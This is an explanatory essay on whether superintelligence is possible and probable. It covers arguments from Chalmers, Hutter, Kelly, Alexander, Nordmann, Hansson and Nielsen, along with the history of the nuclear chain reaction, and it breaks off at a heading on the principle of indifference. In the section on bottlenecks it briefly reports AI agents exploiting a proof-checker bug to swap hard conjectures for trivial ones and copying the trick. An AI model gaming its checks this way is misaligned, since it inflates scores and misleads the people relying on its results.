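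The laws of physics allow machines much faster than the brain. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) cites estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per second. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second at that limit. If each arithmetic operation erased a thousand bits, a machine at the limit could do 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on the same power, 700 to 7,000 times the estimate for the brain. A one-gigawatt data centre has 50 million times as much power as the brain. Nobody can build computers close to Landauer's limit, but a machine could fall far short of it and still be much faster than the brain.

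These figures show only that machines could be faster. Hutter asks whether a program is more intelligent than another if it gives the same answers sooner. He notes that humans are more intelligent than dogs and not just faster. A dog's mind running a million times faster would still not prove theorems. Extra time improves some decisions, such as a chess player's choice of move, but Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information.

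Chalmers thinks that speed and numbers alone could come close to superintelligence. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years, and he puts it at least as far above us as we are above dogs. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so the being would match hundreds of brilliant scientists each thinking 158 million times faster than normal. But the project spent much of its five years building plants and separating uranium, and faster thinking would have sped up that work much less. The being could do in a second only the thinking that did not have to wait for results.

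The usual evidence that many minds can achieve more than one comes from groups. A research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, partly because it divides the work and its specialists complement one another. Copies of a single AI could certainly divide the work, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical systems would complement one another. Hutter adds that an ant colony seems cleverer than a single ant, but that colonies may not keep getting cleverer as they grow, and that human decisions do not clearly improve as more people are involved.

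Whether a vast workforce of human-level AIs would be a superintelligence depends on the definition. The workforce would meet DeepMind's definition if it outperformed whole research fields at virtually everything. Bostrom's definition, which excludes companies, might exclude the workforce too, although copies that shared their memories would resemble a single mind more than a company does.

Mathematical models of an intelligence explosion often don't distinguish between an increase in AI labour and an increase in intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that in much recent work, computational efficiency is what explodes. The same chips do more and more AI labour, but no individual system needs to become more intelligent. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and says that a model of an intelligence explosion is still missing.

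The spread of ability among humans is better evidence about the quality of thought. Einstein's brain was about as large as other people's and had the same kinds of cells, but it produced ideas that most people would not have had in a thousand years. Small changes to a brain can therefore greatly improve its thinking. This does not show that anything could think better than Einstein. Adult heights also vary widely, from under one metre to over two and a half, but nobody could be 30 metres tall.

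There are better reasons to doubt that the cleverest humans are near a ceiling. Chalmers finds it unlikely that evolution happened to reach a ceiling so recently. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who doubts that superintelligence is possible, grants that it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can sustain a civilisation were also the highest possible. Chalmers replies that it would be just as surprising if the two levels were close together. Human brains also had to fit through the birth canal and run on the food people could find, and neither constraint applies to a data centre. These arguments make it very likely that there is some room for intelligence above the human level, but how much is uncertain. Chalmers admits he has no knockdown argument that superintelligence is possible.

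### The extension and amplification premises

Even if better minds can exist, superintelligence will be created only if someone is able to make them. Chalmers argues that human-level AI will lead to superintelligence in two steps. The extension premise is that human-level AI will lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The amplification premise is that AI+ will lead to AI++, or superintelligence. Each step is supposed to happen within decades unless a defeater prevents it. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build intelligent systems, such as a disaster or a decision not to build them.

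The case that AI can go far above the human level depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Their method must be extendible, meaning that they can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot improve the process to produce geniuses. Brain emulation is not extendible either, though emulated scientists running on fast hardware might help to find a method that is. Machine learning looks extendible, because developers can enlarge the system, train it for longer or improve the learning algorithm. An opponent would have to hold that such improvements stop working at about the human level, which would be an odd coincidence. In Go, they kept working beyond that level.

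Amplification needs more than this, because superintelligence is much further above AI+ than AI+ is above us. Chalmers's argument is a version of Good's, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one. The argument works only if gains in intelligence produce proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis. Suppose each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, on a scale where such percentages are meaningful. The 49th generation is then more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent.

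McDermott objected that shrinking gains would converge in this way. Chalmers replied that he defines each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. That is correct, but it leaves open whether such generations would keep coming. However, the thesis doesn't require improvement to continue forever or to occur in every kind of machine. One kind of system that improved steadily for a hundred generations would be enough.

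The positive evidence for proportionality is thin. Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person, and says that a relatively small difference in design ability was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. This is a single case, and the difference in ability may not have been small. Chalmers also reports a teacher's parody of the argument, in which a "superteacher", better than all existing teachers at every kind of teaching, trains even better teachers and so starts a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and pupils' brains have limits that teaching cannot remove. Machines that design machines can change the hardware as well as the training, so their limits may be much further off. But the parody shows that the form of Good's argument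 does not guarantee its conclusion. Chalmers thinks that his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was disappointed that none of his commentators concentrated on it.

### AIXI, the theoretical upper end

Hutter and the AI researcher Shane Legg proposed a measure of intelligence that has a definite maximum. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, and the measure covers every environment that a computer could simulate. An agent's score is:

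**score = sum over all environments of 2⁻ᴷ × expected reward in that environment**

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's counts about a thousandth as much.

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It works as follows:

1. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment, and gives simpler hypotheses higher credence by the same rule.
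2. After each observation it updates all these credences by Bayes' rule.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected reward over the future, averaged over the hypotheses.

No agent does better than AIXI on the weighted average, though a specialised one may do better in a particular environment. However, AIXI is uncomputable, meaning that no program could run it exactly, even with unlimited memory and time. Programs can approximate it, and they improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that the straightforward ones need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily.

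If the measure is a good one, intelligence has an upper limit. But the existence of a perfect agent does not show that anyone could build a machine more intelligent than humans but less than perfect. Hutter compares noughts and crosses with chess. In noughts and crosses, a careful adult already plays perfectly, so no machine can do better. Perfect play also exists in chess but is infeasible to compute, and machines that fall short of it still beat every human.

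Chess also shows that a machine can be far better than people without being perfect, so AIXI's uncomputability is no argument against superintelligence. How much room there is above the human level depends on whether most fields are more like chess or more like noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly. We can't tell which from the definition of AIXI. Hutter doubts that humans are already close to the maximum but says he cannot rule it out.

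A numerical score also would not settle how much better a machine was. Suppose perfect play in some game scores 1 and a program improves from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of less than 1 per cent. If we instead score the program by 1 divided by its distance from perfection, the same improvement raises its score from 100 to 1,000. To say that a machine "far exceeds" humans, we need to know what it can do that they cannot, such as win every match or cure a disease. Critics also question whether an average over all computable worlds is the right measure for machines that will operate in only one.

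### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium), the writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence is many different abilities rather than a single scale, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody calls squirrels superhuman. Kelly expects AI to produce many strange kinds of mind, each better than ours in some ways and worse in others. He adds that, by an engineer's maxim, no design can be the best at everything, so specialised minds will outperform a general-purpose one.

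The first point is a good objection to calling a machine "a thousand times smarter than Einstein". It does not apply to Bostrom's definition, which compares machines with people field by field, without an overall score. The maxim about trade-offs is true of designs with the same resources. A lorry is slower than a racing car and carries less than a train, but it is faster than a bicycle and carries more. Similarly, a general AI could lose to a specialised program in every field and still beat the best human in all of them.

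Kelly's argument is stronger against Good and Chalmers, whose arguments depend on gains in some abilities leading to gains in others. Chalmers partly answers this by arguing that a machine that improved only at designing machines could still build separate systems for fields such as politics and medicine.

Kelly also asks why humans could not be at the maximum of intelligence, since every physical quantity we know of is finite. But a finite limit can be far above the human level, as the speed of light is about 30 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter. Kelly allows that the chance of a superhuman AI is above zero.

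In some fields, though, the limit may be close to the human level. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in the real world, and cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that many practical tasks contain uncertainty that no amount of intelligence can remove. The extreme case is the toss of a fair coin, which a superintelligence could predict no better than a child. Suppose that the best human forecasters call 80 per cent of elections correctly, and that the best possible use of the available information would give 83 per cent. Then no machine could far exceed them without better information. Mathematics does not have this kind of uncertainty, so there may be much more room above humans there. If most fields resembled election forecasting, even a machine that thought much better than any human could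 not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

Progress is also limited by the need for experiments. Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back "thinkism". Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider, and a study of ageing cells has to wait for the cells to age. The need for experiments is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to achieve less, and more slowly, than some people imagine. It is a weaker reason to think that none could exist, because human scientists face the same delays, and a better thinker can choose better experiments and learn more from each.

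### Alexander's theorem

Samuel Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, argues mathematically that a chain of ever more intelligent machines could not start in the way Good described. He considers agents that have unlimited time to list the facts they know. Such an agent believes only truths and knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, and a computer program could generate the full list of its knowledge.

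Alexander ranks these agents by how far they can count past infinity. Ordinals are numbers that extend the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on beyond the finite numbers. The first ordinal larger than every finite number is ω, followed by ω + 1, and much later by ω × 2 and ω². A computer program can represent an ordinal. A program that prints nothing represents 0, and a program that prints other such programs represents the smallest ordinal larger than all of theirs. Alexander defines an agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which the agent knows a program.

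The theorem is that a designer who knows her creation's code, and knows that it believes only truths, always ranks above it. The proof is short:

1. From the code, the designer can write a program that prints every ordinal program her creation would ever list.
2. Since she knows that the creation is truthful, she knows that everything on this list really does stand for an ordinal.
3. Her own program therefore stands for an ordinal too, and by definition it is larger than all of those on the list.
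4. She knows a program for an ordinal that is beyond her creation, so she ranks higher.

If each machine in a chain designed the next under these conditions, intelligence would fall at every step. The chain would have to end, because no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. For example, the first step down from ω must land on a finite number. If that number is a million, at most a million steps remain.

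Alexander takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, not a disproof. The evidence is weak, because the assumptions remove most of what makes one machine more useful than another. Agents with unlimited time gain nothing from being faster. By this standard, a weak chess player who writes a strong chess program is no worse at chess than the program, since she could eventually work through all its calculations by hand. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, accepts that a machine's descendants might be faster and better at solving practical problems even while ranking lower on his measure. He does not claim it is the one true measure of intelligence, and suggests "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name.

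The assumption that the designer knows her creation is truthful is also very demanding. An agent that knows its own code can print an exact copy of itself, which is just as intelligent. This does not contradict the theorem, because such an agent cannot know that it, or its copy, is truthful. Similarly, developers of real AI systems have the code but know that the systems make mistakes, so the theorem does not apply to them.

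The theorem does not apply to collaborators either. Suppose that two machines each write half of a third and keep their halves secret from each other. They may trust each other enough to trust the result, but neither has the whole code, so neither can write the program in step 1. The theorem therefore does not rule out that the new machine could outrank both. But if a single ancestor built both collaborators and could work out the new machine's code and truthfulness from theirs, the new machine would still rank below that ancestor. The theorem also still applies if a designer chooses the design at random, because a designer who knows that the result will be truthful must know that every candidate is truthful, and the proof then covers each of them.

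### Seven bottlenecks

Whatever the ultimate limits are, progress could stop well short of them. Genewein and colleagues list seven things that might slow or halt the move from human-level AI to superintelligence, together with possible remedies:

| Bottleneck | What might relieve it |
|---|---|
| Good training data run out | Simulations, data that AI generates, methods that need less data |
| Demand for money, chips and energy grows too fast | Income from AI, greater efficiency, more construction |
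| Large pretrained neural networks turn out not to be enough | Additions to present methods, or new ones |
| AI research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out | AI systems that do research |
| AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Learning from direct interaction with the world; large groups of AIs |
| Nobody can test general abilities beyond the human level | AI that helps to create and grade tests |
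| Governments or the public deliberately slow AI down | Economic and military competition |

They do not claim to know which of these would stop progress and which would only slow it. The fifth is the most direct challenge to the idea that present methods can be extended far beyond humans. Genewein and colleagues consider a modern system trained on as much text as today's systems get, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the system would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. If so, training on today's texts may likewise confine a system to today's concepts.

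Systems can pass the human level without human examples, though. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. But a program can use a game's rules to check with certainty whether it has won, and few other fields allow such a certain check. Even proof-checking software can fail. Genewein and colleagues describe a trial in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. This would have raised their scores without improving their mathematics.

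Shortages of electricity and buildings may also limit AI long before Landauer's limit does. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates what AI software could do from what the available data centres can run. In one illustration, the effective computing power that infrastructure supports grows at a rate of 0.25 a year, doubling about every three years. At that rate, a design that needed a thousand times the available capacity could not run for about 28 years.

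Deliberate slowdown differs from the other six because it depends on what people want to do rather than what they can do. Chalmers calls this kind of defeater motivational, and distinguishes it from situational defeaters such as disasters and shortages of energy or money. People who could build a superintelligence might decide not to, so even proof that they could would not make it probable that they would.

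## Why possible does not mean probable

Nothing in physics prevents a well-shuffled pack of cards from coming out in perfect order, but the probability is about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷. A possible event can have any probability above zero.

A proof that people could build a superintelligence would still matter to anyone who had doubted it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.6 probability that superintelligence is technically possible, and a 0.1 probability that anyone will ever build one if it is. Her probability that one will be built is 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06. A proof of possibility raises this to 0.1. She would need some reason to change her mind about what people will do to raise it further.

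### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argues that writers on future technology often hide the gap between possible and probable. He was criticising debates about the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement. A typical argument begins with "if" and a technology that may never exist, then drops the "if" and presents a problem that supposedly needs attention now. For example, it is fair to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. Nordmann objects when this turns into the claim that anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality is complicit in murder, however remote the prospect. He contrasts this with global warming, where nobody called for an ethics of life under water, and people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real.

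Another way to lose the "if" is to assume that a trend will continue. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words on a computer by concentrating. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40, or about five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, "a similar rate of progress" might bring the devices to the speed of natural speech by 2020. That phrase could mean adding the same amount each year, which gives about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or roughly four words, or it could mean multiplying by the same factor each year, which gives 1.4 million bits, a couple of hundred times faster than anyone talks. Neither figure is a useful forecast without a reason to expect that kind of growth.

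Nordmann accuses Bostrom of a similar error. In a 2006 essay, Bostrom wrote that assuming AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann reads this as an inference from "we don't know" to "the odds are equal". That inference would be a mistake, because not knowing whether something will happen is compatible with a credence of 0.05 as well as 0.5.

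Bostrom said that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on an assumption that "could well turn out to be false", which stops short of claiming equal odds. Even this modest claim about probability needs evidence about how AI research is going, not just the fact that nobody has proved AI impossible. There is far more such evidence now than in 2006.

Nordmann argued that ethical concern is scarce and that people should not waste it on incredible futures. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that a cost-benefit analysis can favour preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it is severe enough. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (Michelfelder, 2011) adds that speculation can raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. Both replies are good defences of thinking about unlikely futures, but they do not answer the complaint about "if" and "then", because people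 can have a reason to prepare for an event without having a reason to expect it, as when they buy fire insurance.

### Hansson's tests for mere possibilities

People can imagine far more disasters than they could ever prepare for. In the journal special issue *Nanotech Challenges, Part I* (Schummer and Baird, 2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a way to sort imagined disasters when people know too little about a technology to give meaningful probabilities. Debates about such technologies tend to rely on what he calls mere possibility arguments, which are of the form "A can lead to B, and B would be bad, so nobody should do A." In the positive version, B would be good, so people should do A.

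Some of these arguments are sound. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it might be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should heed the warning because he loses nothing by putting the pistol down. Hansson contrasts this with research on tiny devices that carry drugs to the organ that needs them. The devices might prove toxic after many years of use, but they might also cure diseases better than present treatments do, so the mere possibility of harm is a poor reason to stop the research.

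Hansson offers two tests:

- **Alternative effects.** Look for an opposite effect of A that is at least as plausible as B and matters at least as much. If there is one, the original argument fails. Hansson notes that, strictly speaking, this does not prove the opposite conclusion.
- **Alternative causes.** Ask whether B, or something equally good or bad, is just as plausible without A. For instance, nanotechnology might widen the gap between rich and poor, but so might any useful new technology.

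A superintelligence could cure every cancer, but it could also help someone design a disease worse than any cancer. The argument that governments should pay for a superintelligence because of the possible cure therefore fails the test of alternative effects, unless there is some reason to think that the cure is more plausible or matters more. An argument against superintelligence that mentions only the disease fails the same test. Supporters of either argument would need something more specific, such as evidence about who would control the machine.

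Hansson designed the tests for arguments about what to do, but the test of alternative effects is useful for forecasts too. An unforeseen discovery could bring superintelligence next year, and an unforeseen obstacle could delay it for a century. Without evidence that one kind of surprise is more likely, these possibilities are a reason to give a wider range of dates, but not to move a forecast earlier or later.

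### The technological completion conjecture

Some writers use general principles to argue from possible to probable. The boldest is the technological completion conjecture in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Bostrom counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The conjecture would therefore justify inferring technical possibility from physical possibility. Nordmann accuses futurists of overlooking the gap between the two.

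Bostrom reasons that there are usually several ways to reach the same capability. If nobody funds one of them, later advances may open another, or make the neglected one so easy that a tiny effort is enough. For example, reading the first human genome took an international project 13 years, but a laboratory can now read one in a day.

Bostrom admits that the conjecture could be false in two ways. First, a technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. One candidate is a particle accelerator that reaches the Planck energy, at which physicists expect quantum effects on gravity to become strong. With magnets similar to those in the Large Hadron Collider, whose ring is 27 kilometres round, it would need a ring about 5,000 light years round. Second, people might be able to develop a technology but never do so. American engineers worked from 1958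 to 1965 on Orion, a spacecraft that would be propelled by a series of small nuclear explosions, but nobody has built one.

Neither example refutes the conjecture. Its defenders can reply that material constraints rule out the accelerator, and that somebody may yet build Orion or find another way to travel as fast. But because the conjecture has no deadline, no list of unbuilt machines could refute it, and it does not help anyone predict a date. Someone who accepts the conjecture, thinks that superintelligence is possible and expects research to continue should conclude that people will some day be able to build it. That does not mean they will build it, and Bostrom himself says that people may obtain a capability and never use it.

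### Defeaters and incentives

Chalmers addresses this further question with a condition, concluding that there will be superintelligence before too long "absent defeaters". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard him present the argument, was unimpressed. He wrote for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that the phrase means "absent anything that may get in the way". On that reading, the conclusion would be almost empty, because anything that can happen will happen if nothing gets in the way.

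Chalmers says that such a broad definition of "defeater" would make his conclusion nearly trivial. His own definition covers only what stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have. If no method could take machines beyond the human level, one of his premises would be false, but that would not count as a defeater.

Chalmers's argument also assumes that anyone who has the capacity to do something, is sufficiently motivated and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. Twelve Americans walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, but nobody went back in the next 50 years because the motivation had gone. This is consistent with the principle and shows how much can depend on motivation. Suppose a person gives 0.9 to Chalmers's conclusion that there will be superintelligence if there are no defeaters, but only 0.4 to the absence of defeaters, and thinks that a defeater would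 prevent superintelligence permanently. Her credence that there will be a superintelligence is then 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36.

Chalmers admits that the line between a defeater and a missing capacity is blurry. A shortage of resources, for example, could count as either. This makes little difference to his argument, but it matters to anyone estimating a probability. A chip shortage should lower either the 0.9 or the 0.4, but people can easily leave it out of both.

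Some people think developers will probably be motivated to build superintelligence, because whoever built it first could become very rich or powerful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that in 2024 an official US commission on relations with China proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence, a machine at least as good as the most competent people at most cognitive tasks. They see little public sign that China is in such a race, which suggests that two governments can respond quite differently to the same incentives.

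The principle that people will build whatever brings large enough rewards has two kinds of counterexample. In the first, people try but do not succeed for a long time, if at all. Governments have funded fusion research since the 1950s, but no commercial power station runs on fusion yet. In the second, people hold back. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would not directly affect them. One case is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which the group's list of *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values at 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by mid-century.

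AI Impacts has also studied nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. But as *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains, the cases include hesitation as well as refusal, and many countries did build nuclear power stations. The collection shows that large incentives are not always enough, but not how often they fail, because AI Impacts looked specifically for cases of restraint. Estimating that rate would also require counting the many tempting technologies that people did pursue. AI may also be harder to resist than geoengineering, because an AI company can keep much of what its product earns, whereas a cooler climate would benefit even countries that paid nothing for it.

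### Splitting a claim into steps

None of these principles supplies a probability for superintelligence. Another approach is to split the claim into steps and estimate each one. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, does this with three events:

- A: within about 100 years, people build computers with at least human intelligence.
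- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves, and soon far exceed human intelligence.
- C: this transforms the world beyond recognition.

In Nielsen's account, C can happen only if B does, and B only if A does. The probability of C is therefore:

**p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B)**

Nielsen does not argue for a single value for each factor. He gives the range that he thinks a reasonable person could defend, and a narrower range for people with moderate views:

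| Factor | Reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| p(A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| p(B given A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| p(C given B) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| p(C) | 0.002 to 0.73 | 0.012 to 0.51 |

Superintelligence arrives at B, so its probability depends only on the first two factors. That probability is between 0.01 and 0.81 with the wider ranges and between 0.04 and 0.64 with the moderate ones.

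Nielsen sets lower limits because he thinks a very low credence needs as much justification as a very high one. To give A a probability of 0.01, he argues, a person would need deep insight into how human thought works and how it differs from what computers do, and he doesn't think anyone has such insight. A probability of 0.99 would require similar confidence that there are no hidden obstacles. He suspects that people who give extreme figures without that understanding are just overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time.

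This is a good reply to people who are certain that the idea is nonsense, but not every low credence requires insight. A person can give one lottery ticket out of a million a one-in-a-million chance without understanding the lottery machine. Nielsen's limits are reasonable only if human-level AI is not like a lottery ticket, and whether it is depends partly on how a person chooses her starting probability.

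Someone can think that each condition for superintelligence will probably be met and still think that superintelligence probably won't arrive, because all the conditions have to be met. Suppose she thinks there are five: human-level AI must be technically possible, people must find out how to build it, someone must extend it beyond the best humans, someone must then take it far beyond them, and nothing must stop the work. If she gives each a probability of 0.8, assuming that the earlier ones have been met, the probability of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

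Alternative routes, by contrast, raise the probability of superintelligence. If there are two independent routes, and each has a 0.3 chance of success, the chance that both fail is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 0.51, so superintelligence is slightly more likely than not, even though each route will probably fail.

### How steps and routes mislead

People often estimate the chance of each step separately and then multiply, which is correct only if the steps are independent. The steps to superintelligence probably aren't. Suppose there is a 0.75 chance that present learning methods work for every kind of thinking. If they do, each of five steps has a 0.95 chance of success, and if they don't, each has a 0.35 chance. Any one step, considered alone, then has a 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.8 chance of success. Multiplying the five estimates gives 0.8⁵,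 or 0.33, but the chance that all five succeed is actually 0.75 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵, or 0.58. It is higher because success at the first step is evidence that the methods work, which makes success at the others more likely.

Correlation between routes lowers the total chance of superintelligence. Two routes that each have a 0.3 chance of success give a total of 0.51 if they are independent, but only 0.3 if both depend on the same supply of chips and would succeed or fail together.

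People can also easily mistake the probability of one route to superintelligence for the probability of superintelligence itself. Nielsen's formula covers only superintelligence that comes from machines rapidly improving themselves. If that five-step route has a probability of 0.33, and all other routes together have an independent probability of 0.3, the probability of superintelligence is 1 − 0.67 × 0.7, or about 0.53.

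A sceptic can make almost any future look unlikely by listing enough things that must happen first. Twenty steps with a probability of 0.9 each give a combined probability of 0.12. To reach even 0.5, the steps would have to average about 0.97, and people rarely give estimates that high, even when they would be right. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they add detail. An enthusiast might predict that a particular company will make a breakthrough in 2029, that its AI will rewrite its own code in 2030 and that a superintelligence will follow in 2031. This may sound more convincing than simply predicting a superintelligence by the end of 2031, but it is less probable, because the simpler prediction could also come true in many other ways. One safeguard is to estimate the probability of the final outcome directly as well, and to look for the reason if the two estimates differ.

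### The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1942

The nuclear chain reaction went from a dismissed possibility to a working machine in nine years. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that hopes of getting power from the transformation of atoms were "the merest moonshine". According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he stressed that he was referring to the means and knowledge of the time, and Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr and other physicists agreed. But a biography also quotes him as saying that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercially useful scale. That prediction was wrong, although he was right about the methods available in 1933.

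The physicist Leo Szilard was in London when he read a newspaper report of the speech. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalls that as he crossed a street he thought of a way to do what Rutherford had dismissed. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on how many further neutrons each neutron leads to, on average, after losses. If that number is 1.1, a thousand neutrons become almost 14 million after a hundred rounds, but if it is 0.9, none are left. The physicist Enrico Fermi later recalled that a slightly higher or lower probability of releasing neutrons might have made "all the difference between possibility and impossibility".

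Szilard had shown only that a chain reaction was possible if a suitable element existed, and he did not know of one. Beryllium, his first candidate, seemed able to split only because a published mass for helium was wrong. He wanted to test all 92 elements but could not raise the £2,000 he needed. His 1934 patent application even named uranium as an unstable element of the general kind required. Late in 1938 he found that indium, another candidate, did not split either. On 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, to withdraw it because he could not make the process work.

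That same month, chemists in Germany discovered that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron. Szilard heard the news in January 1939 and thought it very likely that the fragments would release more neutrons. He asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to warn Fermi to keep the idea secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" When they asked him to explain, he said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it, and that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying, he would get excited. Szilard told this story from memory many years later, so the wording may not be exact.

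Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium to find out whether uranium released neutrons. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons after one afternoon's work. They still did not know whether a chain reaction would work. Szilard and Fermi believed that uranium in water would sustain one until the physicist George Placzek pointed out that the water would absorb too many neutrons. Szilard then calculated that graphite looked promising. In December 1942 a team at the University of Chicago that included Herbert Anderson used graphite to produce the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

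Fermi's ten per cent may have been reasonable, even if it looks foolish now. Of ten ideas that each deserve a probability of ten per cent, about one should work. Anyone who had said 90 per cent did better on this occasion, by a likelihood ratio of 9, but one success is not much of a test of anybody's judgement. "When Leo Szilard Saw the Future", in *If Anyone Builds It*, retells the story as part of a case about the dangers of superintelligence, and the example is memorable because Szilard turned out to be right. Cold fusion would suggest the opposite lesson. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, but other laboratories could not reproduce it.

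The chain reaction shows how specific evidence can make a possibility probable. From 1933 to 1938 Szilard's reasoning was correct, but he had little reason to expect success with any particular element. The discovery of fission gave him reason to expect it with uranium, and the experiment in March 1939 made the case much stronger. No similarly short experiment could do the same for superintelligence.

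### When a small probability justifies action

Szilard says he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and Szilard thought it meant assuming one would work and taking precautions. But Fermi could have kept his estimate of ten per cent and still agreed to the precautions. On a simple view, a precaution is worth taking if the harm it does is less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability that it is needed. Suppose secrecy would do 1 unit of harm to physics and, if bombs were possible, would prevent 1,000 units. At ten per cent, secrecy would prevent an expected 100 units of harm, and it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.1 per cent.

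A precaution can also become less useful while the danger grows. Fermi at first agreed to delay publication because most of his colleagues wanted to. When a French team published similar results in March 1939, he decided that secrecy no longer made sense. A chain reaction seemed more likely by then than it had in January, but secrecy in New York could do less to prevent harm.

Rendall and colleagues apply similar reasoning to superintelligence. The political scientist James Fearon had asked how anyone could usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of. They reply that a threat may be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. They say that, given the stakes, even someone who thinks warnings about superintelligence are probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore them. Chalmers likewise thinks that even a small chance of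 an intelligence explosion is worth thinking about in advance. The example of viruses shows that a strange idea can be true, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is likely. The argument for precautions can hold even if superintelligence is unlikely, as long as it is probable enough to make them worthwhile.

If any probability above zero were enough, people could justify almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster. A 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to an expected loss of 0.000008 lives, which would justify very little spending. But if someone also counts 10²⁴ people who might otherwise live in the future, the expected loss rises to a billion lives. Hansson's test of alternative effects is a good defence against this, because at 1 in 10¹⁵ nobody can tell whether a precaution is more likely to prevent the disaster or to cause one just as bad. Fermi's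 estimate of a ten per cent chance of a chain reaction was different, because the recent discovery of fission gave physicists a specific reason to think that one might work.

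## Choosing a starting probability when there are no past cases

There are no past cases of superintelligence to count, so nobody can look up its prior probability the way a doctor can look up how many people have a disease. Some people use a general rule for assigning probabilities without evidence, and others use the rate of events that seem similar. Both methods can give almost any answer, depending on choices that are easy to make without noticing.

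### The principle of indifference

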